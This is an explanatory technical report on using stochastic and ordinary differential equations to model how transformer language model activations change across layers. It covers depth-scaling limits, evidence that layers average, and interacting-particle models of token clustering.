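# Stochastic differential equations as models of how language model activations change across layers

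## What moves through a language model, and what would a stochastic equation say about it?

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and returns a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Most current language models are transformers, which turn each fragment into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and then change that vector in a fixed series of stages, called layers. If we treat the numbers as coordinates, each fragment is a point that moves through a high-dimensional space from layer to layer. A stochastic differential equation describes motion that is partly predictable and partly random. Physicists use such equations for a pollen grain in water, which drifts with the current while molecules knock it about. In the last few years, several groups have tried using them to model how the points inside language models move.

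Researchers have fitted the layer-by-layer motion of activations in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral 7B. All are small or old by 2026 standards, and a result for one may not carry over to another, let alone to the largest current systems.

### From token to hidden state

The fragments are called tokens. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For each token in a text, GPT-2 takes a vector called an embedding from a lookup table and adds a second vector for the token's position. In the medium-sized version, which has 355 million parameters, these vectors have 1,024 coordinates and pass through 24 layers. The vector that represents a token at a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation.

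A layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. For the token at position i, it gives each token j ≤ i a weight proportional to exp(β⟨Qx_i, Kx_j⟩), where x_j is the hidden state of token j, Q and K are learned matrices, and β controls how strongly the largest score ⟨Qx_i, Kx_j⟩ dominates. It scales the weights to sum to one, averages the hidden states with those weights, and multiplies the average by another learned matrix, V. A real layer does this several times in parallel, in separate "heads". The other block, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), is a small network that works on each token's hidden state separately.

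Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running sum is the residual stream. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) writes a layer in two lines: the hidden state plus the outputs of the attention heads, and then that sum plus the MLP's output for it. Rolled into one formula, a layer is

x(l+1) = x(l) + f_l(x(l)),

with x(l) for the hidden states after l layers and f_l for everything the next layer adds. The change from one layer to the next, x(l+1) − x(l), is a step. The subscript on f matters, because each layer has its own weights and the rule of motion therefore changes as the motion goes on; mathematicians call such a system non-autonomous. The argument x(l) matters too, since it has to hold the vectors of all the tokens in the text. *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) writes the same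 recurrence for a single token, which is convenient, but in that form a reader can easily miss that attention makes each token's step depend on the tokens before it.

The model also rescales a copy of the hidden state before passing it to each block. GPT-2 uses layer normalization, which shifts and scales the coordinates to mean zero and variance one, then applies learned adjustments. Llama and Mistral use RMS normalization, which divides the coordinates by their root mean square without shifting them. The residual stream itself is not rescaled, and its length tends to grow with depth. After the last layer, the model applies a final normalization and multiplies the last token's vector by a matrix to produce one score, or logit, for each entry in the vocabulary.

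Researchers follow different objects through the layers. Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, took thousands of short chunks of text and followed the last token of each, because only that token's vector yields the prediction of the next one. Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, follows averages. The path of "dog" is the mean hidden state at each layer, taken over all positions where "dog" comes next. If the corpus held only "he walked the dog" and "she fed her dog", the path would start at the average of the embeddings of "the" and "her", and end at the average of the vectors from which the model predicts "dog". Theorists tend to model all the tokens of one text as particles that move at the same time and pull on each other. A law that holds for averages can fail for individual tokens. In the empirical work,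 the statistics usually describe an ensemble, which is the set of hidden states produced by running many inputs through the same model.

### Layer time and generation time

A differential equation needs a time variable, and a language model has two candidates. Layer time is the layer index within a forward pass, which is a single run of the network. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, puts the usual range at 6 to about 100 layers and warns that, over so few steps, concepts defined by long-run behavior, such as attractors, need finite-time substitutes. Generation time counts the tokens or sentences the model has written. The model picks one token using its predicted probabilities, appends it to the text and runs all the layers again, so each step of generation time contains a complete run of layer time. The weights stay fixed in both and change only during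 training, which Farid treats as a separate timescale.

The tokens and layers of a language model can be laid out as a grid, with tokens as columns from left to right and layers as rows from bottom to top. Layer time runs up a column, and generation time runs along a row. Because attention draws only on the current and earlier positions, adding a column on the right leaves the earlier columns unchanged. Sarfati and colleagues and Quemy study motion up the columns. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, study motion along the top row, recording the final-layer hidden state after the end of each sentence and treating the sequence of those states as the path. An equation that fits one direction may not fit the other, and the randomness has a different origin in each.

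### Drift, diffusion and density

An ordinary differential equation, or ODE, gives the velocity of a state x at each place and time:

dx = f(x, t) dt.

In a very short time dt the state moves by the velocity f times dt. For a well-behaved f, the starting point then fixes the entire path. A stochastic differential equation, or SDE, adds continuous random kicks:

dx = f(x, t) dt + σ(x, t) dW.

Here f is the drift, the average, predictable part of the change in x, and σ sets the diffusion, the size and shape of the random part. When x has many coordinates, σ is a matrix, and the product D = σσᵀ gives the strength of the random kicks in each direction and how they correlate between directions. W is a Wiener process, an idealized random walk with infinitely small steps. Winther, Jeha and colleagues (2026), in *Introduction to Stochastic Differential Equations for Generative Machine Learning*,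 define it by four properties: it starts at zero, its path has no jumps, its change over an interval Δt is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance Δt, and that change is independent of everything that came before. Independence is a strong assumption, and it causes problems for language models that come up later in this report. The equation is also memoryless, meaning that the next change in x depends only on the present state and time.

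Physicists call an equation of this form a Langevin equation, after Paul Langevin, who described a particle in a fluid this way in 1908. *Stochastic Effects in Physical Systems* reserves the name for the case where the noise enters linearly. It also treats any SDE as a family of ordinary differential equations, one for each possible outcome of the random draws. Langevin's own equation follows the particle and uses a noise term for the combined effect of the fluid's molecules, which is far too complicated to track. The language model work has borrowed this use of noise to replace complicated detail.

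A one-dimensional example shows the parts at work. Take the rule

x' = 0.5x + 0.3ξ,

where x' is the next state and ξ is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Start at x = 2. If the first three draws happen to be 1, −1 and 0.5, the path goes to 1.3, then 0.35, then 0.325. Other draws give other paths, but the averages are easy to compute. The mean halves at every step, from 2 to 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The variance obeys its own rule: a quarter of the old variance survives, because halving a number quarters its variance, and each new kick adds 0.3² = 0.09. This gives 0.09, then 0.1125, then about 0.118, on the way to a limit of 0.12 where the shrinking and the kicks balance.

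Written as a step, the rule is x' − x = −0.5x + 0.3ξ, with a drift of −0.5x that pulls the state toward zero and a diffusion coefficient of 0.3. This is the Euler–Maruyama scheme, which computers use to simulate SDEs, with a time interval of one. Because that interval is coarse, the continuous equation that matches the rule's means and variances at every whole step has different coefficients, dx = −0.693x dt + 0.408 dW. Coefficients measured over whole layers are therefore not necessarily those of a continuous motion, and whether a continuous motion underlies a network's layers is a separate question.

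Instead of following single paths, one can follow the cloud. Release a million particles at 2 under the same rule, and after one step they form a bell curve around 1; after two, a slightly wider one around 0.5. The Fokker-Planck equation describes how such a density p changes in continuous time. *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (2025) sets it beside the SDE for a single variable:

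∂p/∂t = −∂(f p)/∂x + ½ ∂²(σ² p)/∂x².

The drift term moves the curve and can squeeze or stretch it, while the σ² term spreads it out. The equation contains no randomness, so the shape of the cloud is predictable even though each particle's path is not. Without noise, the σ² term vanishes, and the remaining equation describes how an ODE moves probability from place to place.

### How a deterministic network gets a noise term

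With fixed weights and a fixed text, a forward pass x(l+1) = x(l) + f_l(x(l)) produces the same hidden states every time, apart from rounding differences in the hardware. Sarfati and colleagues, who fitted a Langevin equation to the layers of GPT-2, state in a footnote that the paths are completely deterministic and that the noise term covers the error of extrapolating from one token's position alone.

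Suppose one text ends in "the river bank" and another in "the savings bank", where each word is one token and "bank" is at the same position in both. The starting vector of "bank" is then identical in the two texts, since it has the same embedding and the same position. In the first layer, attention mixes in information from "river" in one text and from "savings" in the other, and the two hidden states differ from then on. The weights and the text completely determine both paths. But an equation whose only input is the vector of "bank" can't distinguish the two cases at the start, so it can at best describe an average step with a spread around it, which treats the effect of context as noise.

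Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first step moves "bank" by +1 after "river" and by −1 after "savings", along a direction that separates the two senses. In an ensemble with equal numbers of each, the drift at the starting point is 0 and the variance of the noise is 1. If nine texts in ten are about money, the drift is −0.8 and the variance is 0.36. If the law also takes the previous word as an input, the variance is 0 in both ensembles. The network is the same in every case, so the fitted drift and diffusion depend on the collection of texts and the choice of what to leave out, as well as on the network.

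After the first layer, the law does a little better because the hidden state of "bank" now carries some trace of its neighbour. Only measurement can show how much of the context a single vector holds at each depth and how much still arrives later through attention. *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* uses the design with two contexts and one shared word in a practical experiment. It compares the path of the same target word in a literal sentence and in a metaphorical one to see whether the layer-to-layer updates differ systematically.

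Omitted context is the source of noise that matters most for trained models in layer time, but most of the theorems are about noise from random weights. Before training, a network's weights are random numbers. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (Fedorov, Sander and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified untrained transformer, with attention but no MLP blocks and with a fresh random matrix V in every layer. All tokens in a layer go through the same V, so a single random draw moves all of them together, which the paper calls common noise. *Homogenized Transformers* (Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet, 2026) and *Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models* (Agazzi, Bruno and colleagues, 2026) also derive equations with common noise for deep random networks, though the former does so only under some scalings of the model. In all of this work, "random"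 means random across possible networks, and a given text has only one path once the weights are fixed, whether by a random draw or by training.

The sampling of output tokens, by contrast, is actually random. The model divides its logits by a temperature T, converts them into probabilities and draws a token. When T is near zero, it almost always picks the top token, and as T grows, the choice approaches uniform. Sampling noise enters during generation, where it determines which column comes next in the grid, but it doesn't affect how the hidden states move up a column whose tokens are already in place. Carson and Reisizadeh use their diffusion term to cover variation between tokens, local uncertainty and any stochasticity of the model itself, so sampling noise and omitted detail share one coefficient in their equation.

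Finally, an experimenter can deliberately add random numbers to a working model's hidden states to see how it reacts, and then knows the exact size of the noise. Theorists also add noise to their mathematical models. Fedorov and colleagues describe a line of work that gives every token its own independent Wiener process, and they object that nothing in the architecture produces such noise. The objection seems fair for a standard forward pass. Tokens can also behave quite differently as a group under independent noise than under noise they all share.

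### Four levels of success

An equation for hidden states can succeed in weaker and stronger senses. The weakest is to match the statistics of the ensemble at each layer, such as its mean, its spread and perhaps its overall shape. Matching these does not determine how individual states move between layers. In the one-dimensional example, the particles after one step form a bell curve with mean 1 and variance 0.09. Suppose we replace the second noisy step with the noiseless rule x' = 0.5 + 1.118(x − 1). The result is still a bell curve with mean 0.5 and variance 0.1125, so the distribution at each step cannot distinguish the two rules. Yet a particle at 1.3 now always goes to about 0.84, whereas under the noisy rule it goes to 0.65 on average and often lands far from there.

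Winther and colleagues derive the general version of this from the Fokker-Planck equation. If an ODE's cloud has density p at each time, we can add noise of nearly any size and shape, described by a diffusion matrix D, as long as we also add the term (1/2p)∇·(Dp) to the drift. If D is the same everywhere, this term is ½D∇log p, a push toward denser regions that exactly cancels the spreading caused by the noise. One ODE and infinitely many SDEs therefore have the same density at every moment. An equation that reproduces the clouds in GPT-2 layer by layer has passed a real test, but the test doesn't determine how the motion divides between drift and noise.

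A stronger result is to predict the next step of held-out states, which played no part in the fit. This tests how individual points move, because each prediction starts from a particular point. The usual score is R², the share of the variance of the steps that the drift explains. In the one-dimensional example, the true rule explains only about 24 percent of the variance of the third step, because the rest is unpredictable noise. A forward pass has no such limit, because the text and the weights fully determine its steps, so any variance the drift fails to explain measures what the law leaves out. Quemy adds a second score, the likelihood of the real step under the predicted bell curve, which also tests whether the noise term has the right size and shape.

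A realistic rollout is harder still. It starts a simulated token at a real first state and applies the fitted law through all the layers, without correcting it against the real intermediate states. Errors in the drift and the noise accumulate in a way that next-step scores do not reveal. In the "bank" example, suppose that the context pushes the token by +1 or −1 at each of twelve layers, while other influences blur its position enough to hide which context it has. In the real network, the text stays the same from layer to layer, so the pushes all have the same sign and add up to +12 or −12. An SDE draws an independent kick at every layer, as the Wiener process requires. Twelve such kicks mostly cancel and leave a typical displacement of about 3.5, so the simulated cloud is much too narrow even though each step has the right variance. Quemy gives a closely related explanation for why simulated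 tokens ended up too close together in rollouts of Pythia-160M: the fitted noise probably contains lasting traits of each token, and the simulation redraws them at each layer.

A stochastic equation does not explain what the network computes. For "bank", an explanation would identify which attention heads carried information over from "savings", how the MLP blocks transformed it, and how the result raised the probability of a word like "account". The residual stream suits this analysis because every hidden state is the exact sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks, which *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* uses as its starting point. The equation's drift and diffusion matrix average over those contributions. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that a text's meaning may lie in its individual variation around the common path, which they model as noise.

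## Do the layers of a network approach a differential equation as depth grows?

A differential equation describes continuous motion, whereas a network moves its hidden states in a few dozen jumps. The link between the two comes from the way computers solve differential equations. Euler's method, the simplest, computes the velocity f(x, t) at the current state and then moves in a straight line at that velocity for a short time Δt:

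x(t + Δt) = x(t) + Δt f(x(t), t).

With Δt = 1, this has the form of a transformer layer, x(l+1) = x(l) + f_l(x(l)). The same form describes every residual network, meaning any network whose layers add their outputs to a running sum. Around 2018, several groups proposed treating a deep residual network as a numerical approximation to an ODE whose velocity is a neural network, now called a neural ODE. Some researchers have since designed models with continuous depth, but it is a hypothesis that ordinary residual networks approximate an ODE.

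### A step that no flow can make

The form of the update is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because a layer can apply any map g to x by adding g(x) − x.

If a hidden state x has a single coordinate, a layer that adds −2x sends x to −x, so the points 1 and −1 trade places. No ODE on a line with a well-behaved velocity can do this. The path from 1 would start above the path from −1 and end below it, and since both paths are continuous, they would have to meet. But such an ODE has exactly one solution through a given point at a given time, so two paths that meet can never separate. The argument still holds if the velocity changes with time, as it would if each layer had its own weights.

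With more coordinates, paths can go around each other. In a plane, rotating by half a turn takes every x to −x without a collision. But some layers can't be matched by a flow within the same space, whatever its dimension. A layer that flips the sign of one coordinate and leaves the rest alone produces a mirror image, which no such flow can do. A flow also can't match a layer that adds −x, because that layer sends every point to zero and a flow never merges two points that start apart.

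If the updates of any two points differ by less than some fixed fraction, below one, of the distance between the points, the layer can't merge points or swap them on a line. Each point can then move continuously in a straight line from x to x + f_l(x) without colliding with another. Any network whose layers meet this condition has such a motion, so we learn little about a particular network from knowing that the motion exists.

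A stronger claim is that a network's paths approach those of one fixed equation as the network gets deeper. The layer that adds −2x is a single Euler step for dx/dt = −2x over one unit of time. Starting from x = 1, the exact solution reaches e⁻² ≈ 0.135, while the single step reaches −1. If we split the step into L layers that each add −2x/L, two layers give 0, ten give 0.107 and a hundred give 0.133. These values converge to the exact solution because each update shrinks as 1/L and every layer applies the same rule.

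Fein-Ashley (2025), in *Flowing Through Layers*, assumes both of these things and concludes that transformers follow an ODE. In the theorem, every layer applies the same map f, scaled by 1/N for N layers. The map must be Lipschitz, meaning that its outputs at two points differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the points. Under those assumptions, convergence at a rate of 1/N is the textbook result for Euler's method. But GPT-2 and Llama have different weights in every layer and no factor of 1/N, and the paper doesn't show that trained weights vary smoothly with depth. Its convergence experiment uses a ten-dimensional linear equation rather than a transformer.

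The paper's second theorem, on stability, is too strong even for its own setting. It applies the rate at which the continuous flow pulls neighbouring points together to the discrete layers as well. A slow inward spiral in the plane, with velocity −0.1x plus a rotation at unit speed, is a counterexample. In one unit of time the flow shrinks the distance between two points by about 10 percent, while four Euler steps over the same time increase it by about 3 percent.

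### How large each update must be

The limiting equation, if there is one, depends on the size of the updates. Suppose each of L layers adds an update of typical size L^(−b). If the updates are independent and average to zero, their variances add up to L × L^(−2b), and the typical distance travelled is the square root of this, L^(1/2−b). If the updates all point the same way, their lengths add and the distance is L × L^(−b) = L^(1−b).

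| Size of each update | Independent, L = 100 | Independent, L = 10,000 | Aligned, L = 100 | Aligned, L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (b = 0) | 10 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| L^(−1/2) (b = 1/2) | 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| L^(−1) (b = 1) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

For the limit to have finite motion, the distance must stay the same as L grows, which happens for independent updates at b = 1/2 and for aligned updates at b = 1. For an SDE with both drift and diffusion, each update must have a random part of order L^(−1/2) and a consistent part of order L^(−1). The random part of a single step is then about ten times as large as the drift at 100 layers, and a hundred times as large at 10,000 layers. But the drift matters just as much over the whole depth because it accumulates faster.

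The exponent b describes a family of networks of different depths, so no measurement of a single model, such as the 24-layer GPT-2, can determine it.

In a real network the updates also depend on the hidden state, so growth can compound. *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (Marion, Fermanian and colleagues, 2022) proves results for residual networks with independent random weights, as is normal at the start of training, and with each layer's output multiplied by L^(−b). For b below 1/2, the relative change between the first and last hidden states grows without limit as depth increases. For b above 1/2 it tends to zero, so at b = 1 a very deep network with independent weights returns its input almost unchanged. Only b = 1/2 leaves a finite, nonzero random change. At that value, in 10,000 simulated networks with 1,000 layers and 100 coordinates, the middle half of the final hidden states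 were between 1.21 and 1.34 times as long as the initial ones.

For the simplest of these architectures, with independent normally distributed weights and b = 1/2, Marion and colleagues also identified the limit. It is the SDE

dH = √(2/d) dB σ(H),

where d is the number of coordinates, σ is the network's nonlinear function applied to each coordinate, and B is a d × d matrix of independent Wiener processes. The average gap between the network and the SDE is at most a constant divided by √L. The equation has no drift term, since random weights are as likely to push one way as the other. Its noise comes from the draw of the weights and is common to all inputs. The theorem doesn't cover attention, which makes the tokens interact and leads to the particle models of the next section.

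The network instead approaches an ODE when b = 1 and the weights of layer k are the values at k/L of some smooth function. Neighbouring layers then transform their input in almost the same way, so their updates align. In experiments, Marion and colleagues also found a continuous range of cases between smooth and independent weights, in which the right value of b depends on how rough the weights are as a function of depth.

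### What training does to the weights

All of this concerns networks before training. Training could make random weights vary more smoothly from layer to layer, or make smooth weights rougher, and early measurements suggested that which of these happens depends on the architecture. In *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021) trained networks of many depths and used logarithmic plots to estimate how the weights shrink as layers are added. They also checked whether the weights of neighbouring layers become more alike in deeper networks, and separated the running sum of the weights into a smooth trend and a remainder.

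None of the networks was a transformer. The fully connected networks were narrow. They had between 3 and 10,321 layers on a synthetic task with 10 coordinates, and up to 942 layers on compressed images of handwritten digits, with 25 coordinates. The convolutional networks, a type designed for images, had 8 to 121 residual layers and classified small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset.

When the nonlinearity was tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, the result looked like an ODE. The factor in front of each layer's output shrank as L^(−0.7), and the weights inside the layer shrank as L^(−0.3) on the synthetic task and L^(−0.2) on the digits. The exponents add up to about 1, and after rescaling, the weights varied smoothly from layer to layer. However, Cohen and colleagues derived the limit dH/dt = A(t)H + b(t) for this case, which differs from the neural ODE that others had proposed. Because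 the weights inside each tanh also shrink, its input becomes so small that tanh is nearly linear, and the whole network approaches an affine map, a matrix multiplication plus a constant offset.

ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, gave a different result. The smooth trend in the weights shrank as L^(−0.8) or L^(−0.9), depending on the task, but a rough remainder persisted at every depth. This pattern leads to an SDE. On the synthetic task, removing the remainder from the trained ReLU weights raised the loss about tenfold, while doing the same to the tanh networks made no difference. So the apparent noise in the ReLU weights was part of what the network had learned.

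The match with an SDE is suggestive but unproven for ReLU, because the theorem of Cohen and colleagues requires a smooth nonlinearity and ReLU has no derivative at zero. They also allow the weights of different layers to depend on one another, because they do not expect trained weights to produce the memoryless motion that standard SDEs describe.

The convolutional networks fit neither equation. Their largest weights hardly shrank with depth, and the overall pattern suggested a limited number of large weights among many small ones. If a few updates stay large no matter how many layers are added, the activations cannot approach a continuous path.

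*Implicit Regularization of Deep Residual Networks Towards Neural ODEs* (Marion, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that training can preserve an ODE if the network starts as one. The paper considers networks with a factor of 1/L, a smooth nonlinearity and the same initial weights in every layer. It models training as gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small learning steps, and caps the size of the gradients. It proves that the weights of neighbouring layers differ by at most K/L throughout a finite training run, where K does not depend on the network's depth. In the limit of infinite depth, the weights remain a smooth function of depth and the trained network follows a neural ODE.

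The bound on K grows exponentially with training time, although the actual differences grew much more slowly in Marion and colleagues' experiments. Their result for unlimited training requires further conditions, including layers whose width is at least a fixed multiple of the number of training examples. Sander and co-authors proved in 2022 that trained networks can have an ODE limit, but Marion and colleagues point out that this proof applies only to a more restricted setting with a linear activation. The 2023 theorem extends to a version of the transformer modified to make its attention Lipschitz.

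In their experiments on CIFAR-10, whether the trained weights varied smoothly across depth depended on the initial weights and the nonlinearity. With GELU, a smooth nonlinearity, and identical initial weights in all layers, the weights stayed smooth, as judged by eye, and the network classified 79.9 percent of test images correctly. With GELU and independent initial weights, the weights stayed rough after training and accuracy was 85.7 percent. ReLU networks ended up rough from either initialization and scored about 88 percent. In these tests, the networks with smooth weights, which approximated an ODE, were less accurate than the others.

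Language models start from independent weights. *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* (Gibson and Reisinger, 2026) shows that such a network, with updates scaled by 1/L, approaches an ODE as depth grows. The ODE's velocity is an average over the whole distribution of weights that an attention head could have. If the initial weights are symmetric around zero, as they usually are, the average contribution of a head is zero before training, so the activations hardly change across layers, as the table above predicts. Training then shifts all the heads in a systematic way that depends on each head's initial weights, so their contributions no longer average to zero. The systematic part adds up over the layers like the aligned updates in the table, while the independent differences between heads largely cancel.

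The proof covers AdamW, the optimizer used to train most large language models, which adapts the step size for each weight and also shrinks every weight toward zero. This shrinkage keeps the weights within a fixed range, which the proof requires. For L layers with H attention heads each, the error is at most of order L^(−1) + L^(−1/3)H^(−1/2). The same bound holds for every input in a bounded region and any number of tokens. With H fixed, a hundredfold increase in L reduces the second term by a factor of only about 4.6.

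The theorem applies to transformers that have attention but no MLP blocks or normalization, use 1/L scaling, and are trained for a finite number of steps. Tokens in these transformers can also attend to later tokens, whereas those in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama cannot. Gibson and Reisinger leave the L^(−1/2) scaling, where SDEs appear, to future work. With that scaling, the gradients would follow a stochastic equation that runs backward from the last layer, and it is unclear whether the standard theory of such equations applies.

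### Smooth motion or averaging?

Theorems of this kind can't establish which case describes a trained language model. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) used measurements to study this question in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. They consider three ways a network could use its depth. In compositional assembly, each layer builds on the last to reach a new level of abstraction. In procedural assembly, the layers are Euler steps along a smooth path, each covering a different part of it. In ensemble averaging, many layers produce similar, imperfect approximations of the same overall change, and their errors partly cancel.

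They first measured the angle between a token's hidden states before and after each layer, using two million tokens of web text. In Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, the first and last layers turn the hidden state by almost 90 degrees, while a typical middle layer turns it by about 26. For 99.6 percent of tokens, the hidden state turned fairly evenly across the middle layers. For the other 0.4 percent, it barely turned in those layers, and the ones they inspected were the first tokens of documents.

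Across Pythia models of different depths, the average turn per middle layer fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Models from the Qwen-2.5 and OPT families behaved similarly, although the last layer of the OPT models did not make the same large turn. Compositional assembly predicts a different pattern, in which simple tokens finish early and a deeper model repeats the early layers of a shallower one before adding new levels.

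Smaller steps in deeper models are consistent with both remaining accounts, but the direction of the steps helps distinguish them. On a smooth path, successive steps are almost parallel, and become more so as they get shorter. In Pythia, the angle between successive steps was typically large and the correlation between them weak.

The two accounts also imply different rates at which the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, falls with depth. If the layers follow a smooth path, each Euler step of length 1/L has an error of about 1/L², because the velocity changes by about 1/L during the step. If the L errors are independent, they add up to about L^(1/2) × L^(−2) = L^(−3/2). Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the total error, so the part of the loss due to limited depth falls as L^(−3). If the errors all point the same way, it falls as L^(−2). Under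 ensemble averaging, each layer contributes an independent error of about 1/L, so the total error is about L^(−1/2) and the depth-related loss falls as L^(−1). Doubling the depth would cut this loss to an eighth for a smooth path with independent errors, and to a half for ensemble averaging.

Liu and colleagues checked this reasoning on small residual networks without attention. A teacher network with 128 layers generated the target outputs, and student networks with 6 to 48 layers learned to match them. When all the teacher's layers had the same weights, its hidden states followed a smooth path, and fully trained students reached an exponent close to 3. When each teacher layer had independent weights, its hidden states moved like a random walk, and the students' exponent stayed close to 1. In those students, as in Pythia, the steps from layer to layer were even in size and nearly perpendicular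 to one another.

They fitted a formula to the losses of real language models, the Chinchilla models that DeepMind trained in 2022 to study the effects of scale. The formula has separate terms for width, depth and the amount of training data, plus a constant. After they excluded the 40 runs with the highest losses, leaving 203, the depth exponent was 1.2 ± 0.3. When they didn't count the unusual first and last layers, it was 1.1 ± 0.2. An exponent of 3 is six standard errors above the first estimate, which is strong evidence against a smooth path with independent errors. An exponent of 2 is less than three standard errors above that estimate.

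Liu and colleagues conclude that the layers of language models probably average. The exponent alone would not justify this conclusion. Depth and width increase together in the Chinchilla models, so their effects are hard to separate in a fit, though the exponent stayed near 1 when the data were resampled. More seriously, students of the smooth teacher also showed an exponent near 1 when the target probabilities were sharply peaked, because training was then slow and had not finished. An undertrained Euler approximation can therefore produce the same scaling as an average. The nearly perpendicular steps make averaging the better explanation, but Liu and colleagues say they can't exclude another mechanism that would produce both these steps and the exponent.

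Layers that contribute to the same overall change can take nearly perpendicular steps while the activations still approach a smooth curve as depth grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 100 layers adds 1/100 of the sum of a shared vector of length 0.3 and an independent error of length 1. The error is the larger part of each step, so two successive steps are about 85 degrees apart. Over all the layers, though, the shared parts add up to a length of 0.3 and the errors to only about 0.1. With 10,000 layers, each adding 1/10,000 of such a sum, the errors would add up to about 0.01, but successive steps would still be about 85 degrees apart.

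If language models average in this way, their infinitely deep limit would be an ODE for the shared part, with no diffusion term. The limit of Gibson and Reisinger also arises from averaging. An SDE could still usefully describe a 24-layer model, where the errors have not averaged out, but its diffusion term would shrink in deeper models of the same family.

The middle layers may not all do the same job. Liu and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on Pythia-12B with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". They corrupted the embeddings of "The Space Needle" to make the model fail, then restored one hidden state at a time. The states that brought back the right answer fell into two groups. Earlier layers gather information about the Space Needle at its own tokens, and later layers extract "Seattle" at the word "downtown". Within each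 group, the effect of restoring a state varied irregularly from layer to layer, which is consistent with averaging among layers that share a role. A single drift rule for all layers would not separate these two roles.

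## What do models of tokens as interacting particles predict?

A limit theorem can show that a network's layers approach a differential equation, but finding where that equation takes the hidden states requires choosing the weights and following all the tokens of a text at once. In *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) chose very simple weights and got a model in which the tokens are particles on a sphere that attract each other. Its main prediction is that all the tokens end up in the same place.

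### Attraction on a sphere

The model keeps only the direction of each hidden state. It places the n tokens of a text at points x_1, …, x_n on the unit sphere in d dimensions, and each point moves according to

dx_i/dt = P_i [ (1/Z_i) Σ_j exp(β⟨x_i, x_j⟩) x_j ].

Time t stands for depth. For vectors of length one, the inner product ⟨x_i, x_j⟩ is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if two tokens coincide and −1 if they are opposite. The square brackets contain the usual attention average, here taken over all tokens including token i, and Z_i is the sum of the weights for token i. The weights are all equal at β = 0, and at large β a token gives nearly all its weight to itself and its closest neighbours. P_i keeps the token on the sphere by removing the part of the average that points along x_i, so P_i y = y − ⟨x_i, y⟩x_i.

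This model has a single attention head, whose matrices Q, K and V are all the identity at every depth. It has no MLP blocks, and unlike in GPT-2 or Llama, tokens can attend to later tokens. The sphere is also a simplified version of normalization. In GPT-2 and Llama, the norm of the residual stream tends to grow with depth, so an update of a given size changes its direction less in late layers than in early ones. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, shows that the choice of normalization changes how fast the tokens come together.

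ALBERT, an older trained language model, closely matches the interacting-particle model because it uses the same weights in every layer. Geshkovski and colleagues ran one randomly chosen Wikipedia paragraph through it and recorded the cosine for every pair of tokens. More and more pairs approached a cosine of 1 with depth, through the 24th and last layer. Extending the model to 48 layers made the clustering stronger. One paragraph is limited evidence, but it shows that trained weights can produce this clustering.

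### Two tokens on a circle

In the smallest case, there are two tokens on a circle and β = 0, so each token moves toward the plain average of both. If their positions are the angles θ₁ and θ₂, the equation reduces to

dθ₁/dt = ½ sin(θ₂ − θ₁), dθ₂/dt = ½ sin(θ₁ − θ₂).

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives d' = −sin d for the angle d = θ₂ − θ₁ between the tokens. The solution is tan(d/2) = tan(d₀/2) e^(−t), where d₀ is the initial angle. Two tokens that start 90 degrees apart are about 40 degrees apart at time 1, 15 degrees at time 2 and 6 degrees at time 3. Exactly opposite tokens stay opposite, because the sine of 180 degrees is zero. But tokens that start 179 degrees apart are 90 degrees apart after about 4.7 units of time, and then converge just as the first pair did.

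A larger β slows the tokens' approach to each other, because each token attends more to itself. The equation becomes d' = −2w sin d, where w = 1/(1 + exp(β(1 − cos d))) is the weight each token gives to the other. For tokens 90 degrees apart, w is 0.5 at β = 0 but only 0.0067 at β = 5, so they approach each other about 75 times more slowly. For tokens 10 degrees apart, w is 0.48 even at β = 5, so nearby tokens still merge quickly.

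### One cluster eventually, several for a long time

The general theorem states that, for any number of tokens n and any β ≥ 0, all the tokens converge to a single point from almost every starting arrangement on a sphere in three or more dimensions. The exceptions, such as two exactly opposite tokens, have probability zero. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* takes this result from other work, including *Synchronization on circles and spheres with nonlinear interactions* (2024). The key step is to show that only a single cluster can be stable, because in any other arrangement there is some direction in which pushing all the tokens brings them closer together. A circle has too few directions for this argument. For the circle, Geshkovski and colleagues proved convergence only for β up to 1 or above a multiple of n², and *Synchronization of mean-field models on the circle* (2025) later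 covered the values in between.

The theorem describes infinite depth, and the wait can be very long. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, proved that several clusters can survive for a time that grows exponentially with β. They start the tokens in a few small caps on the sphere, so that each token's cosine with the centre of its cap is at least 1 − ε. Let α be the largest cosine between points in different caps, after a slight enlargement of the caps. If the caps are small and far enough apart for the given β, the tokens within each cap nearly merge, and the groups stay apart at least until time

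(ε/n) exp((1 − α)β).

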